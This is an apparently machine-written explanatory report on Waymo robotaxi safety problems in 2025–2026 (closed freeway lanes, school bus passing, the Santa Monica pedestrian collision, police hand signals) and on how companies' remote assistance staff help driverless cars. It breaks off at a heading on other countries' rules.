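The recall covers 4,488 cars with the fifth or sixth generation of the ADS. The June recall covered only the fifth, so the newer system evidently did not solve the problem. Wilkins reports no help requests from the 11 cars, and Waymo says the defect may cause a car to enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. That suggests these were also silent failures, although an agent might have helped some of the cars to leave.

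Most of Waymo's half a million weekly rides never came near a closed freeway lane. The eleven entries in 40 days are few compared with total rides, but the number of entries per closure the cars encountered would be a more useful rate. Waymo's filings for the June recall don't include the number of closures.

Waymo said that none of the closed-lane events behind the November recall led to a collision or injury, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. This is weak evidence of safety because there were only 11 events. Even if each entry into a closed lane had a 24 percent chance of causing a crash, there would be about a 5 percent chance of no crashes in 11 entries. The true risk is probably much lower.

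### Which three cars?

The state's account differs slightly from Waymo's. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, quotes Jonathan Groveman, a spokesperson for California's DMV, who said three cars on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, entered a construction zone on November 5. Waymo's filing has three entries on November 9.

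The simplest explanation is that these were different cars. The three near Burlingame would then be among the eight that Waymo counted up to November 6, and the three on November 9 would be additional. But both accounts involve three cars, so they could also describe the same cars, with one date wrong.

KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, places the Burlingame entries in the previous week. That timing fits November 9 better, but the article gives the same week for an incident with police cars that Groveman dated to November 6.

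If the Burlingame cars entered on November 5, they did so before Waymo's new limits took effect, so their entry isn't evidence that the limits failed. Either way, Waymo's own filing shows that the limits failed to keep three cars out on November 9.

### The traffic break and the freeway ban

On November 6, the day Waymo narrowed its limits, one of its cars tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The officers were conducting a traffic break, in which police cars slow down across the lanes with their lights on and hold back the vehicles behind them so that the road ahead can be cleared, for instance after an accident. The closure moves with the police cars, so no map can include it and no cones mark it.

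Auto.cz's *Autonomní taxíky Waymo nesmí na kalifornské dálnice. Stahují se ze všech* explains that the car treated the police as an obstacle and tried to overtake them. Overtaking a slow vehicle is normally reasonable, but these vehicles were enforcing a closure. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before officers blocked its way.

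The police had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident, according to Auto.cz. Officers stopped the car by blocking its path, and neither account mentions a help request. The June remedy had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but Waymo's filing describes that improvement only for cars that detect they may be in a construction zone. A traffic break on an otherwise normal freeway would not necessarily trigger it.

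The DMV's November 11 freeway ban applies to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV justified the ban partly by emphasizing that the November incidents came after Waymo had already restricted its cars and taken corrective action over the similar incidents in May.

To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. This requirement covers more than how the cars respond to cones, and the order has no end date.

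Waymo's own nationwide pause, which began the same day, applies only to commercial rides. The company continued to test on freeways with trained specialists in the driver's seat. These specialists can brake or steer as soon as the ADS heads for a closed lane, which a remote agent who only gives advice cannot do.

This was at least the third time in 2026 that Waymo had restricted freeway driving, after doing so in April and May. Potter counts it as the second halt to freeway rides in California, perhaps because the April restriction followed incidents in Phoenix.

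Waymo filed recall 26E086 on November 19, together with a separate one, 26E087, about police hand signals at intersections. Waymo had no final remedy for closed lanes when it filed, and Rivers reported on November 30 that the company was still working on one. As an interim remedy, it is keeping its cars off freeways. This removes the danger to freeway road crews, but it makes trips slower and adds other safety risks. Auto.cz calls freeways the safest type of road, and a robotaxi on city streets passes more pedestrians, cyclists and intersections.

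### Poles, gates, debris and animals

Waymo's cars have had trouble with physical barriers such as poles, gates and chains, as well as with cones, which close a lane without physically blocking it. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) lists an earlier recall over how Waymo's cars detected and responded to poles and similar permanent objects, and another over errors in predicting how a towed vehicle would move.

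In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 cars because they could hit gates and chains. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) limits the recall to software from before a release on November 7, 2024, about six months before Waymo filed the recall.

Chains are hard to detect partly because they are thin, and fallen wires are thinner still. Suppose a lidar scans the scene in horizontal lines 0.2 degrees apart. At a distance of 30 meters, neighboring lines are about 10 centimeters apart, so a level chain 2 centimeters thick can fit between them. A line is certain to hit the chain only when the car is within about 6 meters of it, but a car traveling at 25 mph needs about 9 meters to brake on dry asphalt, even with no reaction delay. In practice, a sagging chain crosses several lines, and cameras may detect it earlier.

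A pole is much easier to detect because it crosses many scan lines, and a map can include it because it stays in one place. Waymo still needed a recall over poles, which suggests that detection is only part of the problem. The software also has to classify an object correctly and steer around it. If the ADS misses a pole or treats it as harmless, nothing reveals the error until the car hits the pole.

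The ADS must determine whether debris is dangerous to drive over. If it brakes hard for every plastic bag, another car may hit it from behind, but a piece of metal of the same size could destroy a tire. If the ADS cannot determine whether an object is dangerous, it can stop and request help from a remote agent, as in SAE International's example of an empty bag. This works only if the car detects the object early enough to stop.

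In April 2026, a Waymo car in Mountain View, California, hit debris with its front right tire while driving in the leftmost lane near a highway ramp. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* describes no stop or help request before the contact, so the initial contact looks like a silent failure. The car then slowed to a stop in its lane with its hazard lights on. The report also mentions a passenger car and gives the Waymo's speed as zero, so a second collision may have happened after the Waymo had stopped. Nobody reported an injury.

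Animals in the road can also move suddenly. SlashGear reports that a Waymo car ran over a dog in November 2025 and that the dog had to be put down, but it does not report whether the ADS detected the dog. If the dog ran out 5 meters ahead of a car going 25 mph, the car could not have stopped in time even with perfect detection, and a remote agent could not have answered before the collision. If the dog was visible from much farther away, the ADS either missed it or responded badly.

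## School buses, children and police directing traffic

A robotaxi can detect everything on a street and still misjudge what the people there need it to do. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for school buses, then drove on while the buses were still signaling them to wait.

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign that swings out from the left side. Every state requires drivers in both directions to stop for them on a two-lane road without a median, but the rules for wider roads and roads with medians vary by state (Education Week, 2026). Drivers must stay stopped until the bus turns off its lights and folds the sign away, whereas at an ordinary stop sign they can go as soon as the way is clear. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transportation for Austin's school district, said Waymo's cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, according to School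 Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

### How a prediction update sent cars past buses

The federal investigation began with a video from Atlanta. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street, paused, and then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off. It continued down the whole left side, past the stop arm. Waymo said the bus was blocking the driveway its car was leaving and that the lights and stop sign were not visible, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. That may explain why the car started moving again, but the stop arm should have come into view as it rounded the front of the bus.

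NHTSA opened its investigation on October 17. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) reports that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and that investigators thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

Waymo identified a cause that month, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The ADS has a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. For example, a robotaxi should move if it is in the way of a city bus that is trying to pull out. To apply this rule, the software has to predict what the bus is about to do.

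A software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the ADS predicts the intentions of other road users. With the new method, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The feature for priority vehicles had been in the software earlier without causing this behavior. The fault appeared only when the new prediction method fed into that feature, so testing either part alone could easily have missed it.

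The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's first known case, which it found through its own monitoring, was on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Its engineers traced the cause in October while studying an increase in how often cars passed buses. The increase suggests that some cars had passed buses before the release too.

On October 30, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. The company installed it between November 5 and 17, decided on a recall on December 2 and filed it on December 10. Recall 25E084 covers 3,067 cars, all of which had the defect. Waymo linked the defect to 12 citations between September 25 and November 14, but to no collisions.

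The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over waiting for a school bus with active signals. This is a more reliable fix than improving the car's predictions, because the car should wait even when its prediction is wrong. But the rule helps only if the ADS recognizes that the signals are active.

### The violations that followed

By November 20, Austin's school district had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. That is at least seven more than the citations Waymo attributed to the defect, so the cars probably had other problems with buses too.

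Austin ISD complained in its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that five of the passes came after Waymo had assured the district on November 5 that updates were in place. In one of them, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. These five passes are weak evidence that the fix didn't work, because Waymo only began installing it on November 5 and some cars may still have had the old software.

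That excuse does not apply to the later cases. The district said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025) that on December 1, a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. Early that month, the district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. Hafezizadeh said two or three more violations followed. On December 19, according to Education Week, a Waymo car drove through the opposing lane as a child prepared to cross the street to a waiting bus.

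The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. Five of them happened after the November letter, over about five school weeks, excluding the holidays. That rate of about one a week is somewhat lower than the earlier 1.5 a week, but with so few cases the difference could be chance.

The January 12 violation had a different immediate cause. The car drove on after a remote agent wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. A rule about waiting for active signals cannot prevent that kind of mistake. Two days later, another car passed a bus on a special-needs route, NTSB investigators reported. They also added a March 25 case to their inquiry, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

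The district had asked Waymo in November to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused, a district spokesperson said in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Complying would have removed more than eight hours of service a day, including both rush hours. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that Waymo had less drastic options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking software to route them away from buses.

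On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy worked. It covers 2,895 Waymo cars with the fifth-generation automated driving system, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA knows of happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). At one violation a week, Austin alone would have had about 20 in the school weeks between the end of March and early November. The district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, so it is unlikely to have missed them all. Waymo's later changes therefore probably worked where the recall remedy did not, although the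 cars may also have been avoiding the buses. The lack of citations in Atlanta is weaker evidence because, as Koopman notes, reports there depend on someone catching a car in the act.

### Are human drivers any better?

Education Week cites an estimate that human drivers illegally pass stopped school buses 42 million times a year nationwide. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the November 2025 updates had made its cars better than human drivers in this area, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, estimates very roughly that the cars' record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers.

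The disagreement depends on how much of the traffic around Austin's school buses is Waymo's. Drivers pass the district's buses illegally a little over 7,000 times a year, or about 3,500 times in half a school year. Waymo's 24 violations in that time were about 0.7 percent of the total. If its cars also made up 0.7 percent of the traffic around school buses, their violation rate was about the same as everyone else's, but if they made up 0.07 percent, it was about ten times as high.

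Suppose Austin had 200 robotaxis and a million other cars, and each robotaxi drove five times as much as an ordinary car. The robotaxis would account for about 0.1 percent of the driving, and their violation rate would be about seven times the average. These numbers are illustrative, and robotaxis may meet buses more or less often than other cars do. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. The answers would allow a much better comparison.

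Koopman also argues that a person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their license. The comparison is a little unfair, because a fleet meets far more buses than one person does. But all the cars run the same software, so they can also be seen as one driver who kept repeating an error after several warnings. Koopman says only about 2 percent of the human drivers caught by Austin's cameras reoffend.

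The August 2025 release also shows a limit of judging safety by total mileage. Waymo's ADS had passed 100 million miles in July, but almost none of those miles could have revealed a fault that appeared in September.

### The collision in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts, based partly on video from a school surveillance camera and the car.

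At about 8:30 a.m., the car dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left onto 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were waiting at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo braked but struck her near its front right headlight. She fell, walked to the curb and reported minor injuries. A remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the street.

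Early descriptions of the collision differed slightly. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) described the girl as running out from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB found a line of traffic at a stop sign. Police said she had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from an on-duty crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

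Waymo said its car slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It estimated, citing a peer-reviewed model, that an attentive human driver would have made contact at about 14 mph. Since energy rises with the square of speed, an impact at 6 mph carries less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

The description fits a reference driver that Waymo's researchers call NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict." This imaginary driver is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The model times the driver's reaction from when the scene begins to contradict what the driver expected, with a delay based on how people responded in recordings of real crashes and near-crashes. NIEON is a more demanding standard than the average driver, who is sometimes distracted.

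If both drivers brake equally hard on dry asphalt, the Waymo has to start braking only about 0.3 seconds before the human to account for the difference between 6 and 14 mph. A computer could plausibly react that much faster, but an error of a few tenths of a second in the model's estimate of the human's reaction time would change the result a great deal.

Waymo's comparison also starts with both drivers going 17 mph, so it doesn't address whether a careful person would have been driving more slowly. The braking formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Braking from a given point removes the same amount of v², whatever the starting speed. The Waymo's braking removed

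17² − 6² = 253

in units of mph squared, and the square root of 253 is about 16. A car going 16 mph or less that braked equally hard from the same point would therefore have stopped before reaching her. The calculation ignores reaction time and the girl's own movement, but she had already crossed most of the car's width, so even a slightly later arrival might have missed her.

The car was well within the 25 mph speed limit, and a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Even before the girl was visible, there were signs that called for caution, because the car was near a school at drop-off time, with a line of cars from which children might emerge. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was appropriately cautious there, including how the ADS is meant to behave around schools at such hours. A human driver might well have hit her too, and neither agency had announced a conclusion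 in the documents that opened their inquiries.

### An officer's signal, after the officer disappears

An officer directing traffic can overrule the traffic lights, so a robotaxi has to obey the officer's hand signals even when the light is green. A Waymo apparently failed to do this in a video from the Bay Area. BroBible's *California Driver Films Waymo Trying To Make A Left Turn* describes the car slowly following a green turn light into an intersection where police had stopped traffic, as other cars sped toward it.

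AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) draws on Waymo's filing to describe the May 8, 2026, collision that led to recall 26E087. The car stopped when an officer signaled it to, but cross traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

A crash report to NHTSA, reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, probably describes the same collision, although the public version omits the exact day. The collision took place in Austin at 10:01 a.m. An officer directed a passenger car into the intersection, and the Waymo slowed to yield, but the two cars still collided. The report gives the Waymo's speed as 8 mph. Nobody reported an injury, but both cars needed towing. The report does not mention that an officer had told the Waymo to stop, or that the Waymo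 had lost sight of the officer.

The ADS did not retain the instruction after it lost sight of the person who gave it. Driving software commonly tracks a cyclist who passes behind a van by estimating where the cyclist should reappear, but this method does not work for an instruction, which has no position. An instruction stays in force until the officer changes it or stops directing traffic, whether or not the car can see the officer.

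Suppose an officer holds back each line of cars for 30 seconds on average, and is equally likely to release it at any moment. The chance that the order to stop is still in force after t seconds out of view is then

exp(−t/30)

The chance that an officer's order to stop still applies is about 90 percent three seconds after the car loses sight of the officer, and about 72 percent after ten seconds. A car that stores the order should therefore keep waiting. Software that relies only on current sensor data no longer detects the officer, so it returns to the usual traffic rules and looks for a gap.

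A robotaxi that obeys an officer's order to stop until it sees a new signal could get stuck. If the officer drives away while a truck blocks the robotaxi's view, that signal will never come. The robotaxi needs a way to detect that the order has ended, such as seeing that the officer has gone, or it needs to request help after a while.

Waymo began installing an update in mid-September, four months after the collision, and finished on November 6, The Straits Times reports. It did not file the recall until November 19, when it also filed its recall over closed freeway lanes, which covers the same number of cars. AutoSpies attributes the delay partly to talks between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. Waymo says the update improves responses to manual commands in general, so it is hard to know how long a car will now wait for an officer it cannot see.

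### Police and fire scenes

Emergencies can require a car to do things that would normally be wrong. In August 2025, a grass fire blocked Interstate 280 near Redwood City, California, and highway patrol officers directed traffic to reverse on the freeway. A Waymo car could not do this, according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site summarizing reporting by TechCrunch. A remote agent called 911, and an officer spent about 30 minutes moving the car to a park-and-ride lot.

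Robotaxis are right to refuse to reverse on a freeway on nearly every trip. During the fire, that rule left the car stranded and took up an officer's time, which is one of several ways a stopped robotaxi can hinder emergency crews. To respond correctly, the software would have to recognize the officers and also recognize that they had suspended a rule it should otherwise never break.

Machine Herald reports that a Waymo car drove into an active crime scene in Atlanta in February 2026, and a first responder had to disengage its automated driving system. A crime scene may be marked only by tape or a parked patrol car, and drivers are expected to infer where they can't go.

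Police have also had trouble getting a robotaxi to pull over. In June 2024, an officer in Phoenix turned on his lights behind a Waymo that had been driving in an oncoming lane near a construction zone. The car reportedly ran a red light before stopping in a parking lot (techyes, *Phoenix waymo car pulled over traffic stop oncoming lane police*). It may have been clearing the intersection first, which would be sensible if an ambulance were behind it, but a police officer may want the car either to let him pass or to stop.

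A car that reads every gesture correctly must still decide whose gestures to obey. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what it should do if someone who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light. If the car obeys anyone, a prankster can send it into traffic, but if it obeys only people in police uniforms, it may ignore a crossing guard or a neighbor trying to keep it away from a fallen power line. A remote agent looking through the cameras could often tell whom to obey, provided the car stops and requests help.

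## How a car asks for help and what the person can do

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies that run or are developing driverless vehicles about their remote staff. Their replies are the fullest public account of what happens when an ADS requests help. However, the companies were describing their own operations to a critic, and none would tell him how often its vehicles request help.

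### One request from start to finish

The ADS usually sends a request because something ahead is ambiguous. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from the truck company Aurora, gives the example of an unusual road closure. Waymo's cars may send a request even when the ADS could confidently proceed, which the company describes in its letter to Markey as an extra layer of safety. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as a check on whether the car is empty or clean. At Tesla, a passenger can also ask for help, and the operator then talks to them over an audio link.

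Software passes the request to an available agent with the right training. Waymo certifies its agents separately for each type of request, and their accounts give them access only to the tools they have qualified to use. Someone certified only to check cabins therefore cannot suggest a path around a fallen tree. If one of Waymo's centers has an outage, the software reassigns that center's work to another.

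The ADS stays in control of the car in the meantime. Motional, which develops robotaxis in Las Vegas, says its cars are typically stationary or moving very slowly during these exchanges.

The agent then looks at the scene. Zoox's agents can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up. They can also see the ADS's planned next move, so they can judge the plan as well as the surroundings. Motional's agents have access to the exterior cameras and sensors but cannot see or hear inside the cabin.

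The simplest answer is yes or no, like the one a Waymo agent got wrong about the school bus in Austin. In other cases the agent chooses between plans. A Motional car stopped at a congested pickup area sends a proposed plan with its request. The agent can approve that plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around the blockage. Agents at May Mobility, a Michigan company that runs driverless shuttles, can approve maneuvers that the vehicle normally may not do on its own.

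The agent can also suggest a path. In a video Waymo has published, the agent proposed a path, but the ADS had detected a cyclist about to enter it, so the car waited. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room. The agent then proposed that it merge back into traffic, and it did.

All seven companies say that their ADS checks an agent's advice against current sensor data and will not follow unsafe advice. Waymo tests this in every software release. The check works better for a suggested path than for a factual answer. A cyclist in the path shows up on the sensors. But if the ADS asks whether a bus's lights are flashing, its own sensor data is probably unclear, so it has little to check the answer against.

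After answering, a Waymo agent returns to a general pool and waits for the next request, which will probably come from a different car. Each exchange usually takes seconds.

Collisions and police stops take longer, and Waymo sends them to a separate Event Response Team of its most experienced agents. These agents talk to passengers and officers, arrange towing and collect the data that regulators require. A car that detects a collision should pull over even if no one on the team has confirmed it.

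### Most requests end before anyone answers

Waymo told Markey that its ADS resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent answers. For example, a delivery truck blocking the lane might drive off, or a few more seconds of sensor data might show that the truck is parked and the car can go around it. The number of requests would therefore greatly overstate how often a Waymo car acts on a person's advice.

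The share that the ADS resolves first also depends on how quickly people answer. Suppose the ADS is equally likely to resolve a question at any moment and needs five seconds on average. The share of questions it has resolved after t seconds is then

1 − exp(−t/5)

Slower agents would make the cars look more independent, because the ADS would resolve more of its questions before an agent answered. For example, if agents took ten seconds to answer, the ADS would resolve about 86 percent of its questions first. If they took two seconds, the same software would resolve about 33 percent. These times are hypothetical, since Waymo says only that an answer takes "a matter of seconds."

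A question counts as "resolved" once the ADS no longer needs an answer, whether or not the ADS resolved it correctly. The questions that reach a person are likely to be harder than average, because the easy ones are resolved before then.

### Who can move a car

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies whose remote staff can drive a car directly. The table compares the companies as of early 2026, based on their letters and *Remote Back Seat Operators* by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Aurora operates trucks, and the other six work mainly on passenger vehicles.

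| Company | What remote staff can do | Where they work | Driver's license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise only | Coppell, Texas; Pittsburgh | US |
| May Mobility | Advise and approve maneuvers | Ann Arbor, Michigan | US |
| Motional | Advise and approve plans | Las Vegas | US, with a few exceptions for disability |
| Nuro | Advise only | United States | US |
| Tesla | Advise, nudge the car, or drive it at up to 10 mph | Austin; Palo Alto, California | US, held for at least three years |
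| Waymo | Advise; an unused tool can prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph | Arizona; Michigan; two cities in the Philippines | US or Philippine |
| Zoox | Advise only | United States | US |

A Tesla operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and the ADS grants access. The car then limits the operator to 10 mph. The system checks connection quality and the vehicle's condition before it accepts any commands. Without taking full control, an operator can move the car slightly forward or backward, restart its systems or change its destination.

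Tesla describes direct control as a last resort for rare cases. It lets the company move a badly placed car without waiting for a police officer or a Tesla employee to reach it, which is useful when the car's ADS can no longer act on advice. But it is remote driving in SAE International's sense, so safety over those few meters depends on a person watching through cameras. A car driven this way at 10 miles per hour would be moving faster than the Waymo in Santa Monica was, by Waymo's estimate, when it hit the girl.

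Another argument against remote control is security. Interiano points out that Aurora's trucks have no function for remote steering, braking or acceleration, so an intruder who broke into the system could not drive one. An intruder could presumably still send bad advice, which the ADS would have to reject. Tesla requires its operators to log in with a hardware key and encrypts their commands.

Waymo's tool is for a car that has stopped on a fast road in the lane next to the shoulder. A specially trained agent in the United States can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. At that speed, 15 meters takes about 17 seconds. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. The company does not regard it as remote driving. That is debatable, because getting a car to move at a set steering angle is closer to driving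 than answering a question is.

In 2025, Waymo had the German testing company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance. The auditors spent several days at one of the centers and assessed whether the agents were assisting the cars rather than driving them remotely. Waymo says the auditors confirmed that its practices follow the AVSC's guidance. An outside audit is better evidence than a company's own description, but this one covers what agents are allowed to do and doesn't measure how often they are right.

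The companies also differ in how much their staff watch the cars. Waymo's agents wait for requests, while Tesla's operators watch a queue of requests and cannot connect to a car whenever they like. Zoox says its staff monitor its robotaxis but play no part in the driving until a request arrives. This difference could matter when a car makes a mistake without asking for help. But Zoox doesn't explain whether its staff watch the road through the cars' cameras or only follow the cars' locations on a map, which would not show that a car had misread a row of cones.

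### How many agents there are, and where

About half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines. The rest, including the whole Event Response Team, work in Arizona and Michigan.

In February 2026, Waymo gave a figure of about 70 agents for its 3,000 cars, which is the number working at any one moment rather than the total employed. A week has 168 hours, so keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 70 × 168 ÷ 40 = 294 people working 40 hours each, and more to cover vacations and training. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* mistakenly describes the 70 as the entire remote staff.

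The figure does limit how much human attention the average ride can receive. Having seventy people on duty at all times provides 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo was giving about 400,000 rides a week at the time, which leaves an average of 106 seconds per ride, even if the agents never paused and did nothing else. The real average must be lower, because agents also wait for requests and deal with empty cars. The upper limit still allows one short answer on every ride, or a long intervention on a few.

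Waymo does not appear to have published a newer count of agents. Jalopnik reported that Waymo's fleet had more than 3,800 cars in September 2026, and it had grown to roughly 4,000 by late October. If 70 agents were still on duty then, each would have covered about 57 cars instead of 43. But Waymo may well have hired more agents, and it expects requests to grow more slowly than miles driven.

Of the seven companies, only Waymo has remote agents overseas. Markey's office objects partly because those agents hold Philippine driver's licenses. A US license shows that the holder has passed a test on American traffic rules. Waymo replies that it trains its Philippine agents in local road rules, requires good English and a clean driving record, and leaves the most complex emergencies to its American team.

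A US license doesn't guarantee that an agent knows the local traffic laws, because each state writes its own. An agent with a Michigan license may not have learned when a driver in Texas must stop for a school bus on a divided road. Training on that rule would probably help more than a US license. But someone who has driven in the United States for years will have seen many school buses, and that experience is hard to teach in a course. The best evidence would be agents' error rates at each site for the same types of request. Waymo measures how often its agents are correct but didn't include the results in its letter.

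Motional makes an exception for a few agents who can't get a driver's license because of a physical disability, according to Markey's office. They might judge a traffic scene as well as anyone.

Training at Motional takes about 60 days and includes practice on a closed course. May Mobility's trainees begin in simulation, then work with real vehicles on private roads before they assist vehicles on public roads. Waymo's trainees replay recordings of real events, and its agents have to recertify every six months. A Waymo agent who makes a mistake loses certification at once and has to retrain. Waymo also tests applicants for color blindness, which makes sense because agents may have to tell a car what color a light is.

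Working hours vary more than training does. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts, day or night, while Tesla's typically spend 7.5 hours at their screens. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. A long shift may be less tiring if requests are rare, but an agent who has waited an hour for a request may also be slower to understand it. The letters contain no data on whether agents make more mistakes late in a shift.

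### What Motional's agents get asked about

Only Motional gave Markey figures on what its requests are about. In 2022, about 90 percent of its remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026, that had fallen to about 6 percent. Motional attributes the drop to software that is better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. Its agents' answers may also have contributed, because the company can use the paths they review as training data.

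The figures are shares of all interactions, not rates per mile, so they do not show whether Motional's cars need less help than before. Suppose that in 2022 the cars made 100 requests over some distance, 90 about static obstacles and 10 about other things. If the other requests stayed at 10 over the same distance, requests about obstacles would have to fall to about 0.6 to make up 6 percent of the total, and the cars would need help about a tenth as often.

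But if requests about obstacles had stayed at 90, a 6 percent share would mean 1,500 requests in total, so the cars would need help 15 times as often, mostly with other things. Motional's explanation makes a fall in obstacle requests much more likely than such a large rise in total requests. The mix could also have changed because the cars now drive in different places, or because they stop and request help in situations that engineers used to avoid. Markey's office also notes that Motional's cars typically still had a person on board to supervise, which makes them a poor guide to a fully driverless service.

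### American rules on remote staff

No federal standard governs where remote agents work or what qualifications they need, according to Markey's office. Zoox is a partial exception, because the special NHTSA permission it needed to run robotaxis without steering wheels comes with training and reporting requirements for its remote staff.

On March 31, 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' remote assistance and said he would soon introduce a bill setting standards for agents' location and qualifications, connection delay, and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He does not appear to have introduced it by early December.

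A separate proposal in Congress, the BUILD America 250 Act, would apply to driverless trucks. Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs On A U.S. Only Leash* (2026) reported in May that the act would require remote assistants, dispatchers and remote drivers to work in the United States or its territories. That would make little difference to Aurora, whose agents all already work in Texas and Pennsylvania.

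When the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to the companies in February, Florida was the only state that required remote operators to be in the United States. California came close to passing a much stricter law. State senator Dave Cortese's bill, SB 1246, originally covered remote assistants as well as remote drivers. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, it would have required both to work in the United States and hold a California license, and companies to have at least one of them for every three passenger cars.

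If that ratio had applied to Waymo's whole fleet of 3,000 cars, the company would have needed 1,000 agents on duty, about 14 times as many as it had. It would also have had to replace its staff in the Philippines, at least for cars in California.

The Reason Foundation objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that the bill set the same requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants, although their jobs are very different. The distinction is fair, because a remote driver who looks away for two seconds can hit someone, while the ADS keeps driving if an assistant does the same. But the school bus in Austin shows that an assistant's answer can also determine whether a car breaks the law, so assistants may still need some rules.

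The bill still covered assistants when the Assembly Committee on Transportation (2026) considered it on June 22. By the time it reached the governor, its rule on location and licenses applied only to remote drivers, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* (Office of Senator Cortese). The bill also seems to have dropped the fixed ratio. According to a digest on CalMatters, it instead requires companies to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they may need at once.

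Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1246 on September 30, 2026, and most of it takes effect on July 1, 2028, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Its rule on where remote operators can work will change little. Waymo can keep its agents in the Philippines as long as California accepts that they only give advice, and Tesla's operators, who can drive the cars remotely, already work in the United States. The law's requirement for "local incident technicians," who must go to the scene when a car is in trouble, may have more effect.

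California's DMV also regulates remote staff. It reviews Nuro's California-based assistants and adds them to the company's permits, and Zoox says it follows the DMV's training requirements. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds and move a car within two minutes of being told to. Sarah Boot, an industry lobbyist, described these limits at a hearing on SB 1246 covered in World Journal's *加州法案擬管制自駕計程車「出事須有人到場」業者稱形同遭禁*. For a company whose agents only advise, meeting the two-minute limit depends on the ADS accepting the advice.

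### China, Germany, Japan and the UK

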